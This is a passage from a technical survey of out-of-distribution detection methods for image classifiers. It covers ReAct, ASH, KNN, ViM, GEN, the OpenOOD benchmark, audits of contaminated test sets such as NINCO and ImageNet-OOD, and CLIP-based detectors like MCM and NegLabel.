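Another version of the energy method retrains the network with outliers, as Outlier Exposure does. It penalises familiar images whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below another. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average FPR95 to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for Outlier Exposure.

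### ReAct: clipping the features

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, looked at the features that produce the logits. In an ImageNet classifier, the average value of each feature was nearly the same across features for familiar images. For unfamiliar images the averages varied much more, and a few features were very large. ReAct limits every feature h_i in the last layer before the logits to a maximum c:

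h̄_i(x) = min(h_i(x), c)

It then computes the logits and the energy from the clipped features.

Suppose a class's logit is the sum of three features. A familiar image with features (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) has a logit of 2.4, and an unfamiliar one with (0.1, 0.2, 5.0) has a logit of 5.3. Capping each feature at c = 1 leaves the familiar image's logit at 2.4 but lowers the unfamiliar one's to 1.3.

Clipping also limits the growth in confidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. When every feature lies between 0 and c, the logits are bounded however far the input moves, but they can still be large enough to give a confidence close to 100%.

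Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation causes the large features. This common technique rescales the values inside a network using averages and variances measured on the training data, which are wrong for unfamiliar images. When they used statistics from a batch of unfamiliar images instead, the pattern disappeared, and the AUROC against iNaturalist rose from 0.900 to 0.996. ReAct reached 0.962 without such a batch. But batch normalisation can't be the only cause, because networks with two other kinds of normalisation showed similar patterns.

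ReAct's performance depends on its clipping threshold, c, which it sets at a percentile of the feature values on familiar images. Without clipping, the average FPR95 over the four ImageNet test sets was 58.4%. It fell to 44.6% with clipping at the 99th percentile and 31.4% at the 90th, then rose to 41.5% at the 80th and 74.6% at the 65th. Sun and colleagues chose the 90th percentile using images of random noise. Classifying with the clipped features lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid this loss by using the original features to assign the label.

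### ASH: pruning and rescaling

Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, remove the small features instead of limiting the large ones. Their method, ASH, sets the lowest p% of an image's features to zero and has three versions:

- ASH-P leaves the remaining features as they are.
- ASH-B gives all n remaining features the same value, s₁/n, where s₁ is the sum of the features before pruning.
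- ASH-S multiplies the remaining features by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₂ is their sum after pruning.

The table gives averages over the four ImageNet test sets for a ResNet-50.

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.0% | 0.820 |
| ODIN | 56.5% | 0.854 |
| Mahalanobis | 87.4% | 0.555 |
| Energy | 58.4% | 0.862 |
| ReAct | 31.4% | 0.930 |
| ASH-P, p = 60 | 50.3% | 0.890 |
| ASH-B, p = 65 | 22.7% | 0.951 |
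| ASH-S, p = 90 | 22.8% | 0.951 |

Djurisic and colleagues argue that large networks compute far more detail than classification needs, so most of it can be removed. This explains why accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 75.0% when 90% of the features were removed, but not why detection improved.

Pruning alone accounts for a small part of the gain, so most of it must come from the rescaling in ASH-S. The scaling factor is smaller when the features are more concentrated. If the remaining features make up half of the original total, the factor is e² ≈ 7.4, and if they make up 80%, it is e^1.25 ≈ 3.5. Sun and colleagues had found that unfamiliar images produce a few very large features. Such images would get a smaller factor and therefore lower logits, which may be why ASH-S works.

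The percentage p is the main setting, and its best value differs between versions and data sets. The layer also matters, since adding the scaling factor at an earlier layer of the ResNet-50 cut accuracy from 75% to 5%.

### Deep nearest neighbours

The Mahalanobis distance did very badly in the table above. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fitting Gaussian distributions to so many classes. Deep nearest neighbours (KNN), which Sun, Ming and others proposed in 2022, makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It scales each feature vector to length 1, z = h(x)/‖h(x)‖, and measures the distance to the k-th nearest training vector:

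r_k(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

A large distance means the input is unfamiliar. The scaling removes the features' overall size, so the distance depends only on their relative sizes. Blum and colleagues had used a similar detector on street scenes.

The number k determines how much a single training image can influence the score. With k = 1, one odd or mislabelled training image can make everything near it look familiar. With a very large k, the search reaches beyond small groups of training images, so objects that are rare in the training set look unfamiliar.

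Storage is a drawback. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image, so keeping them for all 1.3 million ImageNet training images takes about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Zhang and colleagues also warn that stored training features may expose private data to attackers.

In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) look for a compromise between the rigid Mahalanobis model and a large store of examples. They divide each class's training images into clusters and give each cluster a box, defined by the lowest and highest value of each monitored quantity. One version of the score counts how many of a new image's values fall outside the best-fitting box for the predicted class, and a high count marks the image as unfamiliar.

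### ViM: the part of the features that logits miss

The last layer of a ResNet-50 turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits. The features can therefore change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit, and no score based only on logits can detect such a change. ViM, which Haoqi Wang and others introduced in 2022, combines the logits with a measurement of the features.

Suppose two features are always nearly equal in familiar images, and the logit is their sum. A familiar image with features (2, 2) and an unfamiliar one with (4, 0) both get a logit of 4. But the first lies on the line where the two features are equal, while the second is 2.83 units away from it.

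ViM does the same in many dimensions. It finds the D directions in which the training features vary most, which form the main subspace, and computes the part of a new feature vector that lies outside it, h^⊥. The length of this part becomes the logit of an extra class:

z_0(x) = α ‖h^⊥(x)‖

ViM(x) = exp(z_0) / (exp(z_0) + Σ_k exp(z_k))

ViM first shifts the origin of the feature space to account for the bias terms in the last layer. It then adds an extra logit, scaled by a constant α so that, on average over the training images, it is as large as the largest ordinary logit. A high ViM score means the image is unfamiliar.

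ViM ranks images by the sum of z_0 and the energy, so it flags an image with unusual features, weak logits or both. The main setting is D, the dimension of the subspace. If D is too small, ordinary variation falls outside the subspace and familiar images appear unusual. If D is too large, the subspace also includes directions that should count as unusual. An unfamiliar object whose features closely resemble those of a known class would stay inside the subspace for any reasonable D.

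### GEN: a generalised entropy

GEN, from 2023, goes back to the softmax probabilities. It sorts them from largest to smallest and sums over the first M:

G(x) = Σ_{j=1…M} p_j^γ (1 − p_j)^γ

A high value means the input is unfamiliar, and γ lies between 0 and 1. The idea is that small departures from a fully confident prediction carry information, and a small γ magnifies them. For example, the probabilities (0.98, 0.0199, 0.0001) and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) have the same MSP. With γ = 1, their sums are almost equal, at 0.0392 and 0.0394, but with γ = 0.1 they are 1.75 and 1.94.

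The limit M is necessary because a small γ also magnifies noise. With γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of one in a million contributes about 0.25, so 900 such classes would contribute about 226 and outweigh the classes that matter.

GEN needs no training data and no access to the features. But because it uses only probabilities, it gives the logit vectors (10, 6, 5) and (4, 0, −1) the same score.

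### OpenOOD

The developers of these detectors used different networks, test sets and tuning, which made their results hard to compare. OpenOOD, a shared code base and benchmark, began to standardise the tests in 2022, mostly on small images. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues expanded the tests on ImageNet and made the rules stricter by requiring developers to tune on validation images whose classes don't appear among the unfamiliar test images. They also dropped the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet images used in many earlier papers, because visible processing artefacts made them too easy to detect.

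| Familiar data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200, ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-1K is the usual set of 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset that takes less compute. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO contains 5,879 hand-selected images. Zhang and colleagues grouped the CIFAR test sets by content. This was too ambiguous with ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so they grouped those test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. The near-OOD sets for ImageNet are therefore harder by definition, but they don't necessarily resemble the known classes more closely.

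The next table lists AUROC for selected post-hoc detectors, with the near-OOD average first and the far-OOD average second. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts a background score computed from a single Gaussian fitted to all classes.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880, 0.907 | 0.803, 0.778 | 0.833, 0.901 | 0.760, 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842, 0.897 | 0.587, 0.694 | 0.619, 0.747 | 0.554, 0.743 |
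| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898, 0.922 | 0.802, 0.829 | 0.826, 0.881 | 0.770, 0.864 |
| Max logit | 0.875, 0.911 | 0.811, 0.797 | 0.829, 0.911 | 0.765, 0.896 |
| Energy | 0.876, 0.912 | 0.809, 0.798 | 0.825, 0.909 | 0.759, 0.895 |
| ReAct | 0.871, 0.904 | 0.808, 0.804 | 0.819, 0.923 | 0.774, 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753, 0.785 | 0.782, 0.806 | 0.824, 0.939 | 0.782, 0.957 |
| KNN | 0.906, 0.930 | 0.802, 0.824 | 0.816, 0.932 | 0.711, 0.902 |
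| ViM | 0.887, 0.935 | 0.750, 0.817 | 0.787, 0.913 | 0.721, 0.927 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best throughout. Six different post-hoc detectors come first in at least one of the eight columns of near- and far-OOD results. ASH leads on ImageNet-1K but does much worse than MSP on CIFAR-10. Djurisic and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.966 for ASH-S on CIFAR-10, but they used a DenseNet and a different set of unfamiliar images. KNN has the best near-OOD result on CIFAR-10 but a worse one than MSP on ImageNet-1K. The main table does not include GEN.

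Much of the progress on ImageNet was on far-OOD images, which are easier to detect. ASH's AUROC was 0.105 higher than MSP's on far-OOD images but only 0.022 higher on near-OOD images. Max logit and energy look like clear improvements on far-OOD images but made almost no difference on near-OOD ones.

Retraining still helped on small images. RotPred, which also trains the network to predict an image's rotation, reached near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs of 0.927 and 0.966 on CIFAR-10, ahead of every post-hoc detector. On ImageNet-1K the best results came from post-hoc scores, and MOS, at 0.729 and 0.828, scored below MSP. The classifier's training affects post-hoc scores too. Training with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 0.782 to 0.822.

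ReAct and ASH, the two best detectors on a ResNet-50, did much worse on vision transformers, where relative Mahalanobis did better. MSP, max logit and ReAct add almost nothing to the classifier's running time, but Zhang and colleagues list ASH and KNN among the methods that can take orders of magnitude longer. Djurisic and colleagues had described ASH's overhead as slight.

Developers can add results to OpenOOD's public leaderboard, so the ranking in the October 2024 table can change. The benchmark was still in use in 2026, when Yahiaoui and colleagues used it to compare their box method with earlier detectors.

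The full-spectrum test adds images of familiar classes whose appearance has changed. For ImageNet, these come from ImageNet-C (blur, noise and other corruptions), ImageNet-R (drawings and other styles) and ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs). On ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 0.10, and MSP's fell from 0.760 to 0.608. The detectors often flag a blurred or drawn dog as an unknown object. MOS's AUROC fell the least, from 0.729 to 0.662. The best near-OOD result, 0.697, came from applying the SHE score to a network trained with AugMix. SHE compares an image's features with a stored template for each class.

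## Audits of the image test sets, 2022–2024

Several test sets used for the ImageNet results above contain objects from ImageNet's own 1,000 classes. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of twelve sets that researchers had used as out-of-distribution data. They counted an image as in-distribution (ID) if it showed an object from any ImageNet class, even in the background, and excluded unclear cases. The table lists nine of the sets. ImageNet-21K is the full collection of about 21,000 categories from which the usual 1,000 come.

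| Test set | Source | Images showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|---|
| Places, as selected by Huang and Li | Places365 | 59.5% |
| Species | iNaturalist | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| The 360 unused categories in the OpenMax tests | An earlier edition of ImageNet | 26.9% |
| Textures | Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | OpenImages | 4.9% |
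| Plants, as selected by Huang and Li | iNaturalist | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap is obvious from the class names. Places has a "hayfield" class, for example, and ImageNet has a "hay" class. Other images belong to a new class but also contain a known object, such as a plate beside a table knife, or a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures.

Better models can score lower on out-of-distribution test images that contain an object from an ImageNet class. In a photograph of an empty desert road, a vision transformer recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, and its high confidence counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole, and its low confidence counted as correct.

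A rough calculation suggests how much this contamination distorts published scores. Suppose a detector separates ID from OOD images perfectly, its threshold accepts 95% of ID images, and the contaminated images score like other ID images. It will then accept 95% of the contaminated images too. Its FPR95, the share of supposedly OOD images it accepts, would be about 57% on Places, 24% on Textures and 2% on the plants. Even if SUN, the other set in Huang and Li's group, were clean, the average over the four would be about 21%. ASH-B averaged 22.7% on these sets. It is unlikely to be that close to perfect, so it probably lowered its FPR95 by rejecting many pictures of ImageNet objects.

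### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a clean test set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), in three steps.

1. They chose candidate classes, more than half of them species from iNaturalist, and excluded any that fitted even one keyword of an ImageNet class. The Sumatran orangutan had to go because ImageNet's class includes the keyword "orangutan", although its Latin name refers only to the Bornean species.
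2. They looked at every image themselves, with a vision transformer's five best guesses next to it as a reminder of the 1,000 classes.
3. They removed images in which an ImageNet object was even partly visible, doubtful cases, and images without the new object, such as photographs of animal tracks.

This left 5,879 images in 64 classes. The reminders could slightly favour the transformer that supplied them, because the reviewers would more easily notice objects it recognised.

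For a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, ViM had been the best detector on the older sets, but the Mahalanobis distance came first on NINCO with a mean FPR95 of 27.5%. Relative Mahalanobis moved from sixth to second with 31.2%, while ViM had 32.6% and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) 51.9%. NINCO also has different classes from the older sets, so the cleaning may not explain every change. But Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested samples of the older sets with the contaminated images removed. On Species, this lowered the transformer's FPR95 by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis and 25.6 with MSP, so contamination had made the gap between the two look smaller than it was.

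The Mahalanobis result doesn't hold for every network. On a ResNet-50 without the extra pretraining, the method's mean FPR95 was 85.9%, worse than MSP's 72.4%. Even the transformer accepted as in-distribution 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often misclassify as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which they misclassify as bagels.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 kinds of simple artificial image, such as plain black or white ones, which a broken or covered camera might produce. They suggest counting a detector as failing a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With one network, a ConvNeXt, MSP accepted none of the black, white and grey images but Mahalanobis accepted all of them, a failure that an average over natural photographs would not have shown.

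### ImageNet-OOD

NINCO's photographs come from several sources, so a detector could still react to differences in how they were taken or chosen. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to isolate the effect of new classes by taking all their images from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as the usual 1,000 classes.

The researchers removed the known classes along with all broader and narrower terms, since a broader class such as "frozen dessert" can include a known one such as ice cream. They also excluded all living things because ImageNet's hierarchy of terms handles them inconsistently. For example, it doesn't list cattle under "herbivore". Another rule covers classes that might count as familiar at a more general level. A classifier trained on dogs and vehicles might have learned to separate animals from vehicles, so a cat would be only a new kind of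 animal. The researchers then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones, which ruled out the viola because it looks like a violin. They spent six hours checking for mislabelled images.

ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images in 637 classes. Checking took six hours, or about 0.7 seconds per image if one person did it, so more background objects from known classes may remain than in NINCO. The two sets complement each other because ImageNet-OOD has no animals or plants and NINCO has many.

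Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives average AUROC for eight of the detectors. In the last column, the familiar images come from ImageNet-R, which shows known classes as drawings, toys and other renditions. A detector of new classes should accept these images and reject those from ImageNet-OOD.

| Detector | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
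|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.480 |
| Max logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.404 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.389 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.359 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.462 |
| ReAct | 0.827 | 0.634 | 0.350 |
| KNN | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.369 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.378 |

ASH-B beats MSP by 0.055 on OpenImage-O but not on ImageNet-OOD, where the largest gain by any detector is below 0.01. Every detector in the last column is below chance, so a drawing of a known object is usually rated more likely to be out-of-distribution than a photograph of a new one. MSP is the closest to chance.

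Yang and colleagues tested whether ImageNet-R is easier to detect than ImageNet-OOD simply because its images are further from the training data. They measured each image's distance to its nearest ImageNet image, using features from a network trained on other data, and compared groups at similar distances. Energy, ViM and ReAct still detected ImageNet-R more easily. For MSP, the difference was not statistically significant.

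They also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence, and MSP scored it as more familiar than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. Under ViM, its rank fell from above 99% to 61.6%. The same thing happened on whole data sets. When each method's threshold was set to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, MSP also rejected 41.9% of the ImageNet-R images that the classifier had labelled correctly, while ViM rejected 68.8%.

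Another check used untrained networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing about the training distribution, so every AUROC should be about 0.5. The AUROC for ImageNet-OOD was about 0.5, but the detectors classified blurred images as out-of-distribution and noisy ones as in-distribution. They also classified ImageNet-R as in-distribution, the opposite of the result with trained networks. This check shows that the scores depend on low-level image properties, but it can't explain the results above.

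The evidence suggests that much of the newer detectors' advantage over MSP on earlier benchmarks came from detecting changes in image appearance. It doesn't mean that they ignore new classes, since several match MSP on ImageNet-OOD.

### Flagging whatever the classifier gets wrong

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that OOD detectors should be tested on whether they flag the classifier's errors. Papers on OOD detection usually justify it as a way to prevent unnoticed errors, but then test whether the detector can identify images from another data set. Under the proposed test, a detector should flag an ordinary photograph that the classifier mislabels, but not a foggy one that it labels correctly. It should also flag every image of a new class, since these all count as errors.

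Their metric is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted images, averaged over every possible threshold. The detector ranks images from most to least trusted, and the threshold sets how many are accepted. Suppose the classifier gets one of four images wrong. If the detector ranks the misclassified image last, the error rates for one to four accepted images are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average 6%. If it ranks that image first, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 52%. A less accurate classifier also raises the value, so a method can't score well by making the classifier produce extra errors that are easy to detect.

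The table gives some average error rates for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. "New subclasses" are held-out members of broad known categories.

| Score | Familiar images | New subclasses | Corrupted images | New classes (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 1.4% | 7.0% | 6.9% | 23.8% |
| Max logit | 2.4% | 8.6% | 7.9% | 22.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 2.1% | 15.8% | 8.3% | 21.9% |

Across six data sets, softmax scores, with or without dropout, ranked at or near the top except on new classes. Jaeger and colleagues say that OOD methods keep their lead on far-OOD images but lose it on near-OOD ones. That claim is too strong for the CIFAR-10 column above, where both beat MSP. But on wildlife-camera photographs of new species, the Mahalanobis detector did much worse than MSP, at 36.0% against 26.7% (lower is better).

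MSP gives low scores to dogs of uncertain breed. This hurts it in new-class detection but helps it detect classification errors, because the classifier is likely to pick the wrong breed for these dogs. Yang and colleagues found that, on a ResNet-50, the AUROC for separating correctly classified ImageNet images from misclassified ones was 0.864 with MSP and 0.777 with max logit. Max logit was no better at separating correctly classified images from ImageNet-OOD (0.863, against 0.869 for MSP). Its small advantage in new-class detection came from ranking misclassified images of familiar classes higher than MSP does, which makes those errors harder to detect.

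Earlier comparisons may also have underrated MSP because of rounding. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which round values extremely close to 1 to exactly 1, so their order is lost. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit numbers raised MSP's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949.

New-class detection is still worth testing separately. Yang and colleagues point to systems that collect data and learn new categories, which need to find new objects and gain nothing from finding mislabelled images of familiar ones. The right response may also differ, since a person can relabel a dog but a new kind of object may require retraining. A combined score also depends on the mix of test images, so if few show new classes, a detector could miss them all and still score well. Jaeger and colleagues partly accept this, because they leave out mislabelled familiar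 images when they report results on new classes. For a system that only needs to flag unreliable labels, though, failure detection is the more direct test, and MSP is hard to beat.

### Open-set recognition and Outlier Exposure at scale

Open-set recognition tests also isolate new classes. In one from *OpenOOD* (2022), a classifier trains on six of the MNIST digits, and the other four count as unknown. Wang and colleagues ran methods from out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition on both kinds of test and found that methods that did well on one usually did well on the other.

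Wang and colleagues then tested the detection of new classes and of changes in appearance separately at ImageNet scale. Max logit had a higher AUROC than MSP on the changed appearances of ImageNet-R (0.867 versus 0.805), but both scored about 0.750 on the new classes of SSB-hard. These results closely fit those from ImageNet-OOD, yet Wang and colleagues recommend max logit because they consider detecting a change in appearance useful in itself. For example, a car trained in daylight may perform worse at night even when every object is familiar.

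The new metric, outlier-aware accuracy, is closer to measuring failure detection. It counts accepted images whose predicted labels are correct and rejected images whose predicted labels would have been wrong. Averaged over thresholds, MSP scored 0.661, max logit 0.658 and energy 0.655. These differences are tiny and again give no reason to replace MSP when the aim is to catch errors.

Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of outliers, was the best method on small images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it raised MSP's average AUROC over six unfamiliar sets from 0.934 to 0.986. The table shows results on larger images, with max logit as the score. The bird columns use a classifier trained on half of the 200 species in a bird data set.

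| Training | ImageNet-R | SSB-easy | SSB-hard | New birds, easy | New birds, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.867 | 0.803 | 0.751 | 0.883 | 0.793 |
| Outlier Exposure with Places | 0.805 | 0.824 | 0.756 | 0.792 | 0.738 |
| Outlier Exposure with YFCC15M (web photographs) | 0.820 | 0.794 | 0.726 | 0.752 | 0.703 |

Outlier Exposure made detection worse in most columns, although Places improved it slightly on both SSB sets. Those gains are hard to interpret because about half of the SSB images show known classes. The losses on birds are easier to interpret, since photographs of scenery contain little information about how an unknown bird differs from a known one.

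This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that the method works when the training and test outliers are close. Detection got worse as the distance between them grew, for both small and large images. They also replaced the usual outliers for CIFAR-10 with YFCC15M, a far larger collection, but the results were no better.

### Classifiers trained on wrong labels

These audits all used classifiers trained on carefully labelled data. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) studied how detectors perform when many training labels are wrong, as they often are in data from the web or from crowd workers. They trained three network designs on a total of 22 versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of clothing photographs. They repeated each training run three times and saved the classifier at two stages of each run, then tested 20 post-hoc detectors on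 the resulting 396 classifiers.

Some versions had real annotation errors, at rates from 9% to 40%. Others had artificial errors at the same rates, either spread evenly or following the real pattern of confusion between classes. The test labels were always correct.

Even a few label errors made detection worse. KNN's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.936 with clean labels, 0.901 with 9% of them wrong and 0.863 with 40% wrong. The Mahalanobis detector fell from 0.961 to 0.879 at the lowest error rate. Some detectors were an exception on the clothing photographs, where Mahalanobis improved from 0.871 to 0.910 with real errors in 38% of the labels.

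Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also split the familiar test images by whether the classifier labelled them correctly. Most detectors could not reliably tell the misclassified ones from OOD images. Noisy training labels increase the number of misclassified images, but the problem remains with clean labels. In the ResNet-50 tests by Yang and colleagues, the AUROC for separating misclassified ImageNet images from ImageNet-OOD was only 0.547 with MSP and 0.618 with max logit.

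Whether this confusion is a fault depends on the system's purpose. A system that withholds doubtful labels should reject both mislabelled familiar images and OOD images, so it doesn't need to tell them apart, but a system that looks for new kinds of object does. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues want detectors to separate OOD images from all familiar ones, whether correctly labelled or not, while Yang and colleagues consider higher trust in mislabelled images harmful for safety. A single score can't easily meet both goals, because it would have to rank mislabelled familiar images below correctly labelled ones but above images of any new class.

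### What later benchmarks adopted

Other researchers have adopted the cleaner image sets. OpenOOD v1.5 includes NINCO, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD among its data sets. Li and colleagues also used ImageNet-OOD in 2025.

Older test sets are still used alongside the newer ones. The 2025 paper still lists ImageNet-O, although a fifth of its images show known classes. OpenOOD v1.5, still in use in 2026, averages the results on NINCO and SSB-hard to get its near-OOD score. If 41.6% of the SSB-hard images score like ordinary ID images, even a detector that perfectly separates the rest from ID images would reach an AUROC of only about 0.79 on that set. OpenOOD uses 980 of the original 1,000 SSB-hard classes, so the share in its version may differ.

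OpenOOD's full-spectrum test addresses the concern about appearance by counting images of known classes as in-distribution even when their appearance has changed. Its usual metric, AUROC, still increases when a detector accepts images of known classes that the classifier mislabels, so it doesn't measure failure detection.

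## Detectors built on large pretrained models, 2021–2026

ODIN and Outlier Exposure made almost no difference when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data set and CIFAR-10 the unfamiliar one. The two have different classes but similar kinds of content, and the best AUROC before 2021 was about 0.85. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) raised it to 0.96 with an existing score, the Mahalanobis distance. They applied it to the features of a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Even the maximum softmax probability (MSP) reached 0.92. The researchers scored about 0.96 when they sorted a sample of the images by eye.

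### Had the network already seen the unfamiliar classes?

ImageNet-21K includes animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10, so the network had probably seen frogs in pretraining even though they were not among the classifier's 100 classes. Some of the comparisons by Fort and colleagues give evidence of how much this matters. BiT is a family of ResNets pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and DINO is a method of pretraining without labels.

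| Pretrained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, smaller ResNet | 87.0% | 0.817 | 0.812 |
| BiT, larger ResNet | 91.6% | 0.901 | 0.837 |
| Transformer, no labels (DINO) | 89.0% | 0.888 | 0.813 |
| Transformer, labels, short fine-tuning | 88.7% | 0.931 | 0.888 |
| Transformer, labels, full fine-tuning | 91.0% | 0.955 | 0.919 |

Exposure to the test classes is not enough to beat the earlier record, since the smaller ResNet had it too and fell short. Labels seem to help, because the transformer pretrained with them did better than DINO at about the same accuracy. But all of these networks trained on collections that included frogs and trucks, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain would remain without them.

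Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer on DNA sequences from known bacteria and one group of unknown bacteria, then tested it on 60 other classes discovered after 2016. The Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.775, compared with 0.648 for an earlier convolutional network. The pretraining data included none of the test classes, so pretraining can help detect classes that are new to the whole system, although some of the gain may come from the change of network.

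### Detection from class names

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Training raises the cosine similarity between the vectors of an image and its own text, and lowers the similarity between the image and other images' texts. To classify a photograph, a user writes a phrase for each class, such as "this is a photo of a dog", and picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the image's.

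Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned this into a detector that needs no training images, only the names of the known classes. If s_k(x) is the cosine similarity between image x and the phrase for class k, their score, maximum concept matching (MCM), is

MCM(x) = max_k exp(s_k(x)/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j(x)/τ)

A low value means "unfamiliar". This is MSP with cosines in place of logits, but the softmax has a different effect here because an unfamiliar image tends to be about equally similar to every name, while a familiar one is more similar to the name of its own class. Suppose a familiar image has cosines of 0.28, 0.12 and 0.11 with three names, and an unfamiliar one has 0.29, 0.25 and 0.24. The largest cosine is higher for the unfamiliar image, but with τ = 1 the familiar image gets the higher score, 0.37 against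 0.34. A temperature of 1 is high for numbers this close together, so the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest cosine and the others, as ODIN's does at T = 1,000.

With ImageNet as the familiar data, MCM averaged an AUROC of 0.908 on the four test sets of Huang and Li, compared with 0.836 for the largest cosine alone. In the same comparison, MCM beat MOS and MSP but not the energy score, which reached 0.923 on a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. Ming and colleagues' claim that MCM outperforms methods that require training therefore holds for only some of the methods they tested.

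### Ten thousand names of other things

MCM can only compare an image with the known classes. Fort and colleagues had shown that CLIP detects unfamiliar images much better when it also has names for the unfamiliar classes. With only the CIFAR-100 names, it detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.695, and adding the ten CIFAR-10 names raised this to 0.947. But developers rarely have a list of the unfamiliar objects a system will meet.

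Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, use a large part of the dictionary instead. Their method, NegLabel, goes through the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a database of English words, and keeps the 10,000 whose text features are least similar to the known class names. With s⁻_j(x) for the image's similarity to negative word j, the score is

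NegLabel(x) = Σ_k exp(s_k(x)/τ) / [Σ_k exp(s_k(x)/τ) + Σ_j exp(s⁻_j(x)/τ)]

A low score again means the image is unfamiliar. Here τ is 0.01, so a word whose cosine similarity is 0.02 higher than another's gets 7.4 times the weight. Some negative words will match a familiar image by accident. To reduce their effect, NegLabel splits the negative words into 100 groups, computes the score separately with each group and averages the results.

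The numerator of NegLabel's score sums over all the known classes, so an image of a dog that could be either of two breeds still scores high. MCM, like MSP, would give it a lower score because of that ambiguity. This probably also explains why NegLabel held up much better than MCM when Jiang and colleagues replaced the standard ImageNet photographs with versions of ImageNet that looked different.

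NegLabel reached an average AUROC of 0.942 on ImageNet. With 10,000 randomly chosen words, it reached only 0.920. With 50,000 selected words, it reached 0.927, because a longer list has to include words closer to the known classes. NegLabel wrongly accepted 1.9% of the iNaturalist plants, presumably because WordNet has many plant names that ImageNet lacks, but 43.6% of the Textures images (FPR95).

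How to choose the words is still an open question. NegLabel chooses them by their distance from other words, but the detector later measures their distance from images. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tries to make the two distances consistent, and *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) also revises the selection method.

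### Intermediate layers and learning from the test stream

All these scores use only CLIP's final features. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) compared the layers of seven kinds of pretrained network. They found that the last layer was usually the best single one, but that averaging confidence scores over several layers often helped. CLIP benefited most, because its layers differ yet mostly agree on the predicted class. Averaging made little difference for transformers trained with labels, and including many layers in the average made a larger CLIP model worse.

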